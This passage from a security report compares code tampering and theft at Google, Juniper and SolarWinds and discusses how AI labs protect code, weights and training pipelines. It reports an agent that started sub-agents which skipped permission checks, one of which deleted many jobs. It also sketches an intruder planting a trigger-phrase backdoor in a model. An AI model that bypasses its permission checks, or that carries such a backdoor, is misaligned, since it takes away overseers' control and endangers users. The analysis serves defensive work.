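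Another difficulty was finding a clean copy to compare with. If a company knows that its code was sound on a certain date, it only has to check what has changed since then. At the Silicon Valley company where Markoff reported intrusions going back more than two years, a backup from 18 months earlier might have contained the same back door as the current code, and comparing the two would not have revealed it. The company would have needed a backup from before the first intrusion, and it could not be sure when that was.

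No Aurora victim is known to have published an outside review of its findings, as F5 did in 2025.

### How long it would take to check every change

A company that suspected tampering could read through its change history. A rough calculation for a company the size of Google shows that the amount of work depends mostly on how much the company can rule out.

About 8,000 engineers reportedly had access to Google's Perforce server. If each submitted one change every working day, they would have made about a million changes in half a year, which covers most of the period when the Aurora intrusions took place. Reviewing each change for five minutes would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 40 people.

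Suppose investigators have identified 20 accounts that the intruders took over. The number is plausible because Kurtz told The Washington Times that the infections were "actually very few". Those accounts submitted 2,500 changes, which one person could read in about 208 hours, or a little over five working weeks.

| What the company checks | Number of changes | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
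| Every engineer's changes for 125 working days | 1,000,000 | About 83,000 hours |
| The changes from 20 compromised accounts over the same period | 2,500 | About 208 hours |
| The changes from those 20 accounts over two years (500 working days) | 10,000 | About 833 hours |
| All changes to one critical program for 125 days, if 30 people work on it | 3,750 | About 313 hours |

The 208-hour check is practical, but it works only if the log can be trusted. An intruder who could submit changes under any name would have had 8,000 names to choose from, and he had no reason to use one that investigators would associate with an infected computer. If he had gained control of the server, he could have edited the log or replaced an old version of a file, and the check would miss his changes.

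Checking every change to a critical program avoids the problem of false names, since the reviewer reads them all, whoever submitted them. For a program like Gaia, this might have been the best use of reviewers' time. It does not help if the intruder rewrote the change history or put a back door in shared code that the program relies on.

Five minutes is also little time to recognise a carefully hidden back door. At half an hour each, reviewing the changes from the 20 accounts would take 1,250 hours, and there may be no back door to find.

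### What a hash-chained history would have added

Some SCMs make it much harder to rewrite history unnoticed. The best known is Git, first released in 2005. It identifies each change by a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. Git calculates each change's hash partly from the hash of the change before it, so altering an old change also alters the hash of every later one.

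Suppose three changes to a calendar program have the hashes A, B and C. An intruder who adds a back door to the first change gives it a new hash. Since B was calculated from A, the second change also gets a new hash, and so does the third. Any engineer with a copy of the original history will find that it no longer matches the server's.

Perforce numbers changes in order, but a change would keep its number if someone replaced its contents. Perforce can check its files against checksums it recorded when users submitted them. But it keeps those checksums on the same server, where an intruder with enough rights could alter them along with the files.

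A hash chain would have made the 208-hour check more trustworthy by showing that nobody had rewritten the history since a particular copy was made, but it would not have shown who wrote each change. A back door that an intruder submits from a developer's computer joins the chain like any other change, and Git accepts whatever author name the user's computer supplies unless the company also requires digital signatures.

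Git also has a disadvantage for confidentiality. Engineers who use it normally have a repository's full history on their own machines, so there are many copies to compare, but a thief needs only one of those machines to take the whole history. A Perforce working copy usually contains only the current version of the files.

### The altered code at Juniper

Juniper, which had investigated a possible attack in January 2010, announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system for its NetScreen devices. These devices were firewalls, which control the traffic entering a network, and also ran encrypted VPN connections.

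The code created two back doors. One was a hidden password that gave anyone who knew it administrator access to a device. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic. In *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, Worrall (2016), Juniper's chief information officer, called the code malicious. Outside experts told Reuters that a nation state or sophisticated criminals had probably planted it (Fortune, 2015).

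Juniper disclosed few details, so independent researchers compared ScreenOS versions from before and after the fix. In the most thorough analysis, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found that the intruders had made it possible to decrypt VPN traffic by replacing a few constants.

The constants belonged to Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. A VPN device needs random numbers to make encryption keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is impractical, as far as anyone has publicly shown.

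At each step the generator has a secret number, s. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret. The weakness is that whoever chooses Q can arrange to know a number d for which P = dQ. From the output he can recover the point sQ, after trying at most 65,536 possibilities for the two bytes that the generator leaves out. He then multiplies the point by d:

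d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret, so he can predict all its later output. Someone who does not know d learns nothing useful.

The intruders replaced Juniper's Q with their own, for which they presumably knew d. They also replaced the expected answer in a self-test, which would otherwise have failed because the generator's output had changed. The output still looked random to everybody else, so no test of it could have revealed the substitution. A reviewer who spent five minutes on the change would have seen one long, meaningless number replaced by another, and would have had to ask where each came from.

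To confirm that the method worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device and installed a version of ScreenOS with their own Q. They set up three kinds of VPN connection, recorded the traffic and decrypted all three using only the recorded data.

Juniper had said that it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which should have protected the encryption even with a replacement Q by hiding the numbers an eavesdropper needed. But because of a programming error in a 2008 release, the second generator never ran. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers had introduced both Dual EC and the error. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), that an unknown party had "further subverted" code that already contained a potential back door.

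This limits what can be inferred about Gaia from the ScreenOS case. The intruders could hide their work in a few constants because the product already had a weakness that suited their purpose. Checkoway and colleagues noted that adding such a capability to a program without such a weakness would usually take extremely invasive changes, which are more likely to attract attention. The hidden password is a better comparison because it was an ordinary back door that needed no existing flaw. The intruders disguised it as debugging code, which programmers use to find mistakes, and it also survived until 2015.

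### How the intruders got the change into Juniper's releases

Juniper's investigators worked out much of what had happened, but the public didn't learn of it until Bloomberg published *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* in September 2021. Bloomberg relied on an internal document and two people involved in the investigation.

In 2012, Juniper discovered that hackers had stolen a file containing ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. It did not realise that they had returned soon after, entered a server where the company prepared new ScreenOS releases, and changed Q. Juniper detected another breach in 2014 but did not connect the two. Both times it concluded that the hackers had only stolen intellectual property. It reported the incidents to the FBI and the Defense Department but played down their importance.

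Bloomberg reported that the intruders added the hidden password in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a version of ScreenOS released in April 2013. The earlier date is more likely because the researchers examined the software itself, although they warned that their sources for release dates did not agree exactly.

The accounts also differ on where the alteration took place. When the news broke, the cryptographer Adam Langley wrote in ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) that it sounded as if someone had subverted Juniper's source code repository. Checkoway and colleagues also wrote that an organisation had gained the ability to change the repository, but they worked from finished versions of ScreenOS and could not see Juniper's internal systems. Bloomberg's sources, who could see those systems, said the alteration took place on a release server.

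The difference affects how to search for tampering. If the intruders altered only the copy on a release server, the repository would have remained clean, and neither the 208-hour check nor a hash chain would have detected the tampering. Juniper would have had to compare what it shipped with the repository.

The 2016 version of *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, reproduces an advisory that lists the affected versions of ScreenOS, four in one series and nine in another. Tampering with a single finished program would have disappeared with the next release, so the intruders must have altered something that Juniper used repeatedly.

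Juniper's official releases contained the intruders' Q from late summer 2012 until December 2015. Outside researchers could date the change by comparing dozens of versions going back nearly a decade, because Juniper's customers had received every version. Nobody outside Google could do the same for Gaia, which ran only on Google's own servers.

Juniper's customers could not find out whether anyone had used the back doors against them. Juniper said in its advisory that there was "no way to detect" use of the VPN flaw. Logging in with the hidden password left a small record, but Juniper warned that a skilled hacker could delete it.

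The company has said little. By June 2020 it had "never publicly accounted for the incident", according to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*. Juniper Networks (2020) replied the following month and blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", according to Bloomberg, but added few new details.

### Whether the Juniper case bears on Aurora

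The 2012 breach at Juniper resembles the Aurora intrusions in some ways. Hackers took over an engineer's computer and stole source code from it, and the company concluded that they had come to steal. Juniper discovered that this was wrong only three years later, during a review of its own code. An Aurora victim that found evidence of theft in 2010 and stopped investigating could have made the same mistake.

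The case also shows that the same people can both look for flaws and plant them. Juniper's investigators blamed a hacking group called APT 5, which researchers link to the Chinese government. The security company FireEye told Bloomberg that the group had long tried to find vulnerabilities in encryption products or introduce new ones. Evidence that the Aurora intruders wanted code to find flaws in it therefore does not rule out that they also wanted to alter it, as the later attack on SolarWinds, another software company, illustrates.

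There is no established link between the altered ScreenOS code and Aurora. The alteration came more than two years after the Aurora intrusions. Bloomberg did not mention Aurora in its account of the investigation, and Symantec connected Aurora with the Elderwood group, not with APT 5. Juniper never clearly confirmed that the 2009 intruders got into its network.

Someone may have stolen ScreenOS code from Juniper in 2009, and the hackers of 2012 may have used it to plan their change. But those hackers began by taking a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. They would have had less reason to do this if they already had the code, though they may only have wanted a newer version.

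## Protecting an AI lab's code and research files from theft

The hackers who altered Juniper's code had earlier copied a file of that code from an engineer's computer. The intruders at Google reportedly reached Gaia through the computers of the people who wrote it. AI labs have the same weakness, because their researchers read valuable files all day and an intruder who controls a researcher's computer can read any file the researcher can.

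An AI lab has more kinds of files to protect than Google had in 2009. Besides product code, it keeps research artifacts such as training scripts, configurations, datasets, experiment results, evaluation sets and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). It also keeps model weights, and anyone who has a model's weights can run the model.

### What an intruder could take from one researcher

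Suppose a researcher is testing a new way to train a model on long documents. Her laptop holds a working copy of the training code and, if the lab uses Git, probably the code's full history. She has notes on which variants failed and a configuration file for the run she started this morning. She is also logged in to the lab's internal documents, its chat system and the computer cluster where it trains its models.

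An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop can immediately copy its files, then use her open sessions to search whatever else in the repository she has permission to read. If a colleague left a password or access key in a script, the intruder can take that too, and perhaps use it to enter a system she has never used.

An intruder would probably find a lab's model weights harder to steal than its code. Researchers run experiments by sending jobs to the cluster, so they can use a model without having a copy of it on their laptops. A lab cannot as easily let them work on code without giving them a copy, because they have to read the code to change it.

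She may also use AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks such as editing code and running experiments. An intruder on her machine could use an agent to search the repository, and this might leave little trace. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed a case in which it was not logging an employee's AI use. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

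Anthropic learned of these agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If an intruder had used the same agents to copy files, nothing would have gone missing, so the theft might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

### The size of each asset and who needs it

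The table lists what a lab might lose, from smallest to largest. The sizes are illustrative round figures. The copying times assume a steady 10 megabits per second, which is slow for an office connection.

| Asset | Illustrative size | Time to copy | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials left in a repository | 1 kilobyte | Under a thousandth of a second | The few people or programs that use them |
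| Configurations for a training run | 1 megabyte | Under a second | The team running the training |
| Notes on methods and results | 10 megabytes | 8 seconds | Most researchers working on related problems |
| Training code | 100 megabytes | 80 seconds | Most researchers and engineers |
| Evaluation sets | 1 gigabyte | About 13 minutes | The people who test models |
| Weights of one model | 1 terabyte | About 9 days | Many people need to use the model, but few need a copy |
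| Training data | 10 terabytes | About 3 months | The teams that prepare it |

The files that most staff need can be very valuable, and they are also quick to copy. A lab might spend months of computing time trying twenty versions of a training method before it finds one that works. The result could fit in a one-page note, and a competitor who read it could skip the versions that failed.

RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that these insights are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. An intruder who reads a researcher's chat messages for a week may therefore learn more than one who copies the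 whole repository and has to work out which parts matter.

A thief with enough suitable chips can run a model from its stolen weights at once, but one who steals the training code still needs data, engineers and a very large cluster to produce a model. A criminal gang would therefore gain little from the code, while a rival company or a state-backed lab could gain a great deal.

### Why limits on outgoing data protect weights better than code

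The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 million bits per second, copying it takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days. Copying the 100 megabytes of training code, or 800 million bits, takes 80 seconds at the same speed.

Anthropic uses this difference in the preliminary "egress bandwidth controls" it announced in May 2025, which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments where it keeps its weights. It explained that because the weights are so large, a low limit would make a theft take long enough that the company could notice the unusual traffic and block it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte". At 10 megabits per second, copying three terabytes would take about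 four weeks.

The same limit would barely slow the theft of code. To make copying out 100 megabytes take nine days, the lab would have to cut the speed to 1,000 bits per second, ten thousand times lower. A two-megabyte web page would then take more than four hours to load. A lab might tolerate that on a cluster that has no reason to contact the internet, but not on a researcher's laptop.

The gap widens if an intruder copies at only 1% of the permitted speed to blend in with ordinary traffic. The weights then take about two and a half years, but the code takes little more than two hours.

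At 10 megabits per second, an intruder could copy 216 gigabytes in two days, slightly longer than the attack on Gaia took. That amount is about a fifth of the one-terabyte model, or more than 2,000 times the size of the training code.

A limit on outbound transfer speed is useful only if somebody is watching the traffic. The Brickstorm intruders stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. In that time, an intruder copying at 10 megabits per second could take about 42 terabytes, enough for dozens of copies of the model. The limit must also apply to the combined traffic on all outbound routes. If each route has a separate limit of 10 megabits per second, an intruder who finds ten routes can copy the weights in less than a day. Storing the weights less precisely, at half a byte per parameter, would halve that time but reduce the model's quality somewhat.

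### What Google changed after 2009

Google's best-known response to intruders inside the network is BeyondCorp, its system for deciding who may use internal applications. Google began work on it when Aurora occurred in 2009, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a page on a third-party website about the system.

Companies had traditionally relied on a firewall around their network and trusted the machines inside it. Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp* (2014) explained that an attacker who gets past the firewall then has fairly easy access to the company's internal systems. Stamos had described much the same thing in 2010, writing that attackers were "ignoring the front door" and going after employees instead. To address this, Google stopped giving its internal network special privileges.

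*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a later paper with the same main title, describes how this works. Google treats its internal network as no more trusted than the internet. Access depends on the user, the device and the device's condition. An inventory service continuously collects information about the devices Google knows, and the system assigns levels of trust. Gateways in front of each resource, such as web proxies and the servers staff use to log in to other machines, can refuse anyone below the required level.

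For example, suppose an engineer opens an internal tool from a café. The gateway checks who she is, whether her laptop is in the inventory and whether its condition meets the standard for that tool, just as it would if she were at her desk. If the laptop has missed several security updates, she might be able to read the office lunch menu but not the source code.

BeyondCorp would have made parts of Aurora harder. Being on Google's network would have given a computer in an overseas office no extra access. An intruder who cracked an engineer's password and used it from his own machine would have failed, because that machine would not have been in the device inventory. However, the intruders reportedly took over the developers' own computers, so a gateway would have identified a known device and an authorised user. Checking the device for missing updates might not have helped either, since the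 browser flaw had no patch at the time.

Akamai, another Aurora victim, made similar changes. Ellis wrote that it first replaced administrator accounts that could log in to anything with accounts limited to particular tasks. Being on Akamai's network had once given people access to everything, but by 2019 services were available only to those who needed them, and an intruder who compromised an employee could reach only what that employee could. Akamai was still making changes nine years after the attack. It had also adopted a method of controlling access to its office network that Ellis later called the wrong path, although he thought the company had learned a lot from it.

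Google also replaced Perforce with its own system, Piper. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, a 2016 article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives scale as the main reason. By January 2015, the repository held 86 terabytes of data, including about two billion lines of code in nine million source files, and more than 25,000 developers used it. Security was a key consideration in the design, but the article does not suggest that Aurora or a flaw in Perforce prompted the move.

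Piper can restrict access to individual files, and it logs who reads and writes them. If someone submits a password or other sensitive data by mistake, administrators can delete the file from the repository and check the log to see whether anyone opened it first. This is harder with Git, because deleting a file from the central repository does not remove it from the copies on engineers' machines. A lab that finds an access key in a Git repository should assume the key has leaked and replace it.

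Despite these controls, all full-time engineers at Google could see more than 99% of the files in Piper. Google could restrict access to important configuration files and business-critical algorithms more tightly. Several years after the theft of Gaia, the company had therefore decided that broad access was worth the risk for nearly all its code.

More than 80% of Piper's users worked through a companion system called Clients in the Cloud, which kept most of the code off their machines. A developer could browse the whole repository as if it were on her computer, but her workspace stored only the files she had changed, on average fewer than ten, and kept them on Google's servers. An intruder on her machine could still read anything she could, but he would have to request the files through Google's systems. The company would therefore be more likely to notice the copying than if he took the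 files from a local copy.

Those records are useful only if investigators can find the intruder's activity in them. Piper served billions of read requests a day, most of them from the machines that build and test software. A security team would need to separate people's reads from the automated ones, then decide what was unusual for each person.

The size of Google's repository offers little protection against theft. Copying all 86 terabytes at 10 megabits per second would take more than two years. But if the average line of code is 40 characters long, the two billion lines total only 80 gigabytes, which would take about 18 hours to copy.

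### What RAND and Anthropic recommend for code

RAND's best-known work on AI security, published by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues in 2024, is about model weights. The security firm Irregular summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways of attacking a lab and estimated which kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, could carry out each one. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

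RAND adapted this approach to algorithmic insights in July 2026. It identified 44 ways of stealing them and proposed five "insight security levels", each building on the one below and corresponding to a more capable class of attacker. A lab can keep weights in a few guarded places, but RAND considered insights "far harder to contain". It presented the levels as a way to assess protection, without prescribing one for labs to reach.

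Anthropic's public commitments also focus on weights. In May 2025, it introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, including more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic explained in its report that someone with stolen weights could run the model on outside computers, away from its monitoring and safeguards. Its wider security programme covered other intellectual property, but the report did not describe that protection in detail.

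In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls for protecting model weights. The table compares what eight of them would do against an intruder on a researcher's laptop if the lab applied them only as the list describes.

| Control | Against copying weights | Against copying the researcher's code |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Make the copying slow enough to detect | Almost no effect, because the code is small |
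| Second employee's approval | Forces him to deceive or compromise another person | No effect unless the lab also requires approval to read code |
| Approved software only | May keep his malware from running | Same effect |
| Hardware security keys | Make fake login pages much less useful | Same effect, but he can use a session that is already open |
| Approved devices only | Keep his own machine out | No effect while he works from her laptop |
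| Limits on where staff can store weights | Block copying to outside cloud storage | No effect |
| Hourly login for privileged accounts | Shorten the time he can use stolen credentials | Little effect, because 80 seconds is enough |
| Central monitoring | May reveal an unusual request or transfer | Less useful, because researchers read code all day |

Several controls protect both kinds of asset by making the laptop harder to take over. Stamos suggested in 2010 that companies consider allowing only approved software. Anthropic claimed only that this measure and its other device security software blocked "less sophisticated malware". The Aurora intruders' custom software might have got past these defenses.

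Anthropic may also apply some of these controls to its code. It does not publish everything it does, and ai.rud.is noted that caveats about six of the ten controls were withheld from the August 2026 report. Outsiders can therefore conclude only that Anthropic's public commitments cover its code much less, not that the code is poorly protected.

Anthropic's ASL-3 commitments do not aim to stop nation-state attackers who can combine several previously unknown flaws. They also exclude "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet defend against such attackers.

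The Aurora intruders, who used an unpatched browser flaw, would probably have been outside the scope of ASL-3. Ellis also cited leaked diplomatic cables that attributed the campaign to Chinese government operatives and people they had recruited. State backing matters particularly for code, because a state-backed lab has the computers and staff to use stolen training methods. The attackers who would gain most from the code are therefore among those ASL-3 is least able to stop.

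*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) describes a company-wide effort to strengthen security that began in April, after Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer accounts have standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Internal services must also verify each other's identity before they communicate, much as BeyondCorp verifies devices and users.

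Blocking outgoing traffic protects the weights and any code and research files on the clusters, but not copies on a laptop that needs internet access. The post also did not say whether Anthropic had reduced the number of accounts that could read its source code.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a similar emphasis. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level unilaterally. The recommendation addresses the theft or modification of models. The policy also proposes dividing up internal access, mainly to prevent sabotage by AI models and misuse by employees, though this would also limit what a thief could read.

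The policy emphasizes weights because it aims to prevent catastrophic harm, and stolen weights give a thief a working model with no safeguards. Code theft mostly harms the lab's competitive position, but RAND warned that leaked insights could, in some cases, lower the barriers to dangerous AI capabilities. If a lab protects its weights well but loses the method for making them, it may only delay a rival with enough computing power.

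### Thefts and leaks at AI companies

The clearest criminal case involved an employee. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. According to the indictment, he copied more than 500 confidential files over about a year. He allegedly pasted material from Google's source files into the Notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

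Ding had a valid account and a company laptop, so BeyondCorp's checks would presumably have let him through. Bandwidth limits would not have helped either, since copying a few files a day moves very little data. Narrower read permissions might have reduced what he could take, but only if the files he copied were not part of his work.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its tool for programmers. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the leak to a packaging error and reports that it exposed proprietary technology and internal plans. At 40 characters a line, 500,000 lines is about 20 megabytes, which someone could copy in 16 seconds at 10 megabits per second.

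Claude Code is a program that customers use to work with a model, so its source code is different from the code that trains the model. Limiting what employees can read would not have prevented the leak, because the company's own release process sent the code out. Checking the contents of each release would have been more useful. The company can replace a leaked password, but it cannot get back code that outsiders have copied.

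The same OECD entry reports that Anthropic accused Chinese firms of extracting Claude's capabilities through large networks of accounts. The method, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers and requires neither the weights nor the source code. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its restrictions on distillation and anonymous use to increase the incentive to steal weights. The same reasoning seems to apply to training code.

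Another incident shows why credentials belong on the list of assets. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a service. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that they had not reached any weights or customer data.

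None of these incidents closely resembles Aurora. The nearest recent parallel remains the May 2026 breach of GitHub, in which an attacker used one employee's device to copy internal repositories. Public cases are also a poor guide to how common theft is, because a company may not know that someone has copied its files, or may choose not to disclose it.

### Narrow read access and the cost to open research

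Restricting who can read code limits how much an intruder can steal through one compromised machine. In a lab whose researchers are divided equally among 20 projects, an intruder who compromises one laptop can get all the code if every researcher can read everything, but only about a twentieth of it if researchers can read only their own project's code.

Suppose an attacker wants the code for one project, and about 5% of the lab's laptops belong to people on that project. If he infects ten laptops at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the project is about 0.95 to the power of 10, or 60%. So he has about a 40% chance of getting the code, compared with certainty if it is open to everyone.

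Those odds do not apply to an intruder who chooses his targets, as the intruders at Google seem to have done. If he can look up which 50 researchers have access, restricting access to them only gives the lab another chance to catch him.

Open access to source code had specific benefits for Google. When the compiler team, which maintains the software that translates source code into programs, found a mistake, it could search the entire repository for the same mistake and fix it everywhere. Because the team could also test its settings on all of the company's code, it cut the processor time that Google's Java programs spent clearing unused memory by more than 50% between 2014 and 2015.

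*Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* may overstate the system's benefits, since it is Google's own account of something the company had invested heavily in. It acknowledges that a single shared repository would not suit organisations that hide large parts of their code from other groups. It also reports that openness caused a problem unrelated to security, because some teams came to depend on the internal details of other teams' code, which made that code harder to change.

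Restricting access to code and research files would take up an AI lab's staff time and cause researchers to miss ideas. If each of 1,000 researchers asked to see another project's code once a week, and each request took 15 minutes of staff time, requests would take 250 hours a week. That is about six people's full-time work, which a large lab could manage. The missed ideas are harder to measure. A researcher may not ask for a method that would solve her problem if she doesn't know that another team has found it. Safety researchers may also need to read training code and results from many projects to judge how a model will behave.

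An AI lab can set different access rules for different assets. Credentials don't belong in a repository at all, and removing them causes researchers little inconvenience. Few people need to copy model weights, so strict approval for copying them disrupts little work. The newest training methods are the hardest to decide on because they are valuable to a rival and also useful to colleagues. Google's practice of restricting a small fraction of its files is a starting point, but an AI lab may find that the files worth restricting are the ones its researchers most want to share.

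As a compromise, a lab could let researchers open any ordinary file but require approval for more than, say, 2,000 files a day. At that rate, an intruder would need over twelve years to copy all nine million source files in Google's 2015 repository. An intruder could still copy a 2,000-file project in one day, so the lab would need tighter limits for its most sensitive projects. The limit also works only if researchers read code from a central server, as most of Google's did, and do not keep full copies on their laptops.

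In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that networks cut off from the internet would be practical for its work within one or two years. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by 19 October the company had built prototype environments with extreme security restrictions and was running workloads in them to test how much they would reduce productivity. It planned to move some inference, the running of finished models, into isolated environments soon. Inference is probably easier to isolate than research because it requires the model weights but not hundreds of people reading and changing code.

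The company also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Such records could help it notice someone copying code he had permission to read. By 1 July 2027, it intends to complete most of a list of security improvements to protect its weights and model training. Anthropic has not published its productivity measurements, which would give other labs a better basis than the rough estimates above for deciding how much of their research to close off.

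## Protecting an AI lab's code, builds and models from alteration

Restricting what researchers can read does little to prevent alteration, because an intruder on an engineer's computer can change anything the engineer can. An intruder at an AI lab also has more to alter than the intruders at Google had in 2009, because a model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as on code.

### From the repository to the deployed model

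Suppose a lab is training a model that customers will use to write software, and an intruder has taken over the laptop of an engineer on the training team. The intruder wants the finished model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request, and could attempt this at any of seven stages.

| Stage | What happens there | What he could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Engineers submit changes to the training code | The code, under the engineer's name |
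| Third-party packages | The lab downloads code that outsiders wrote | A supplier's code, before the lab downloads it |
| Build | The build system turns source code into the programs that run the training | The finished program |
| Dataset | A team collects and filters the text the model will learn from | The examples in it |
| Training run | A cluster adjusts the model's weights | The settings, or the job while it runs |
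| Checkpoint | The cluster saves copies of the model | The saved weights |
| Deployment | The lab loads the weights onto the servers that customers use | Which program or model file the servers load |

An inspection of the repository would reveal a change at the first stage but could miss a change at any of the others.

### Two-person review

If the intruder submits his change to the repository from the engineer's laptop, he cannot approve it there, and two-person review gives a colleague the chance to stop it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, a description of the company's internal controls last updated in May 2024, states that most source code at Google needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author, and that the owners of a system must approve changes to it.

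Code review would have been a serious obstacle to an Aurora-style intruder, unless the intruder also controlled a reviewer's computer, as the intruders at Google may have done.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Researchers once deliberately sent flawed changes to Linux developers. Two-person review caught most of the flaws but not all, according to an older version of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a public standard for protecting code and builds.

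The review rule also depends on the server that enforces it, because someone who controls the server doesn't need a developer's permission or a reviewer's approval to change the code. The same document describes an attacker who broke into the server that held the source code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes.

### The altered builds at SolarWinds

In December 2020, SolarWinds disclosed that intruders had put a back door into its Orion software, which many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US government used to manage their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the intruders first entered SolarWinds' development environment on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion.

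*SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes malware that ran on a build server and waited for it to start building Orion. The malware then replaced one source file with a version containing the back door, and restored the original when the build finished. SolarWinds' developers could not have found the back door by reading the code in their repository, because the intruders never put it there.

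SolarWinds signed the finished updates and distributed them as usual. It estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed them. SecurityWeek reported that the intruders seemed interested in only a few hundred of these customers, and sent them further malicious software.

Two-person review could not have caught this change, since nobody submitted it for review. An intruder using a developer's account might not have been able to make the change if developers could not log in to the build server. But Stamos found that the Aurora intruders collected administrators' passwords, which would often give access to a build server on the same Windows network. A lab therefore has good reason to keep the accounts on its build machines separate from those on its office network.

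### What the SLSA levels would have stopped

The current SLSA standard covers both the gap at PHP and the one at SolarWinds. Its Build Track grades how well a company protects its build process. Version 1.2 added a Source Track for how people write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). Both tracks rely on provenance, a verifiable record of which source, inputs and build process produced a given file.

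The table summarizes each level and its likely effect on an intruder who has a developer's identity but does not control the servers.

| Level | What the company must do | Effect on the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Keep its code in an SCM | His change appears in the history under the engineer's name |
| Source 2 | Preserve the full history, with provenance | He cannot remove or backdate his change later |
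| Source 3 | Enforce its own rules on every change | He cannot skip a required step, such as a test |
| Source 4 | Have a second person approve every change | He has to deceive or compromise somebody else |
| Build 1 | Record how it built each program | Little, since this level is meant to catch mistakes |
| Build 2 | Use a hosted build platform that signs the record | He cannot pass off a program he built on the laptop, or one he altered after the build |
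| Build 3 | Harden the build platform | The engineer's account does not let him interfere with a build while it runs |

SLSA's *Build* describes level 2 as protection against tampering after a build and level 3 as protection against tampering during it. SolarWinds needed level 3, because the intruders were already on its build server and a signed record from that server would have been of limited use.

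A company can reach Build 3 while still letting any engineer submit code without review. Its build platform would then turn an intruder's change into a product, with accurate provenance. The missing review would have helped an Aurora-style intruder much more than a weak build server. Source 4, which requires review, would have mattered most at Google if its review rules for Gaia in 2009 were looser than they are now, which no public account establishes.

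### Rebuilding a program to check it

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Many ordinary builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a tool writing the build time into the program. Engineers have to remove such differences before a comparison of builds is useful.

If SolarWinds had built every release of Orion twice, on two servers that shared no accounts or administrators, a back door inserted on one server would have made the hashes of the two programs differ. To stay hidden, the intruders would have had to alter both servers in the same way.

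Rebuilding on a second server would have caught the tampering at SolarWinds, and it might have caught the replaced constants at Juniper if, as reported, the intruders changed them on a release server. It would not catch a change that an intruder submits under a developer's name, such as any back door submitted to Gaia's repository, because both servers would start from the same altered source.

### Checking a program before it runs

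A company that reviews and records everything correctly can still run a program that skipped both steps. Google addresses this with Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which checks programs when they are deployed on Borg, the system that runs them across Google's data centres.

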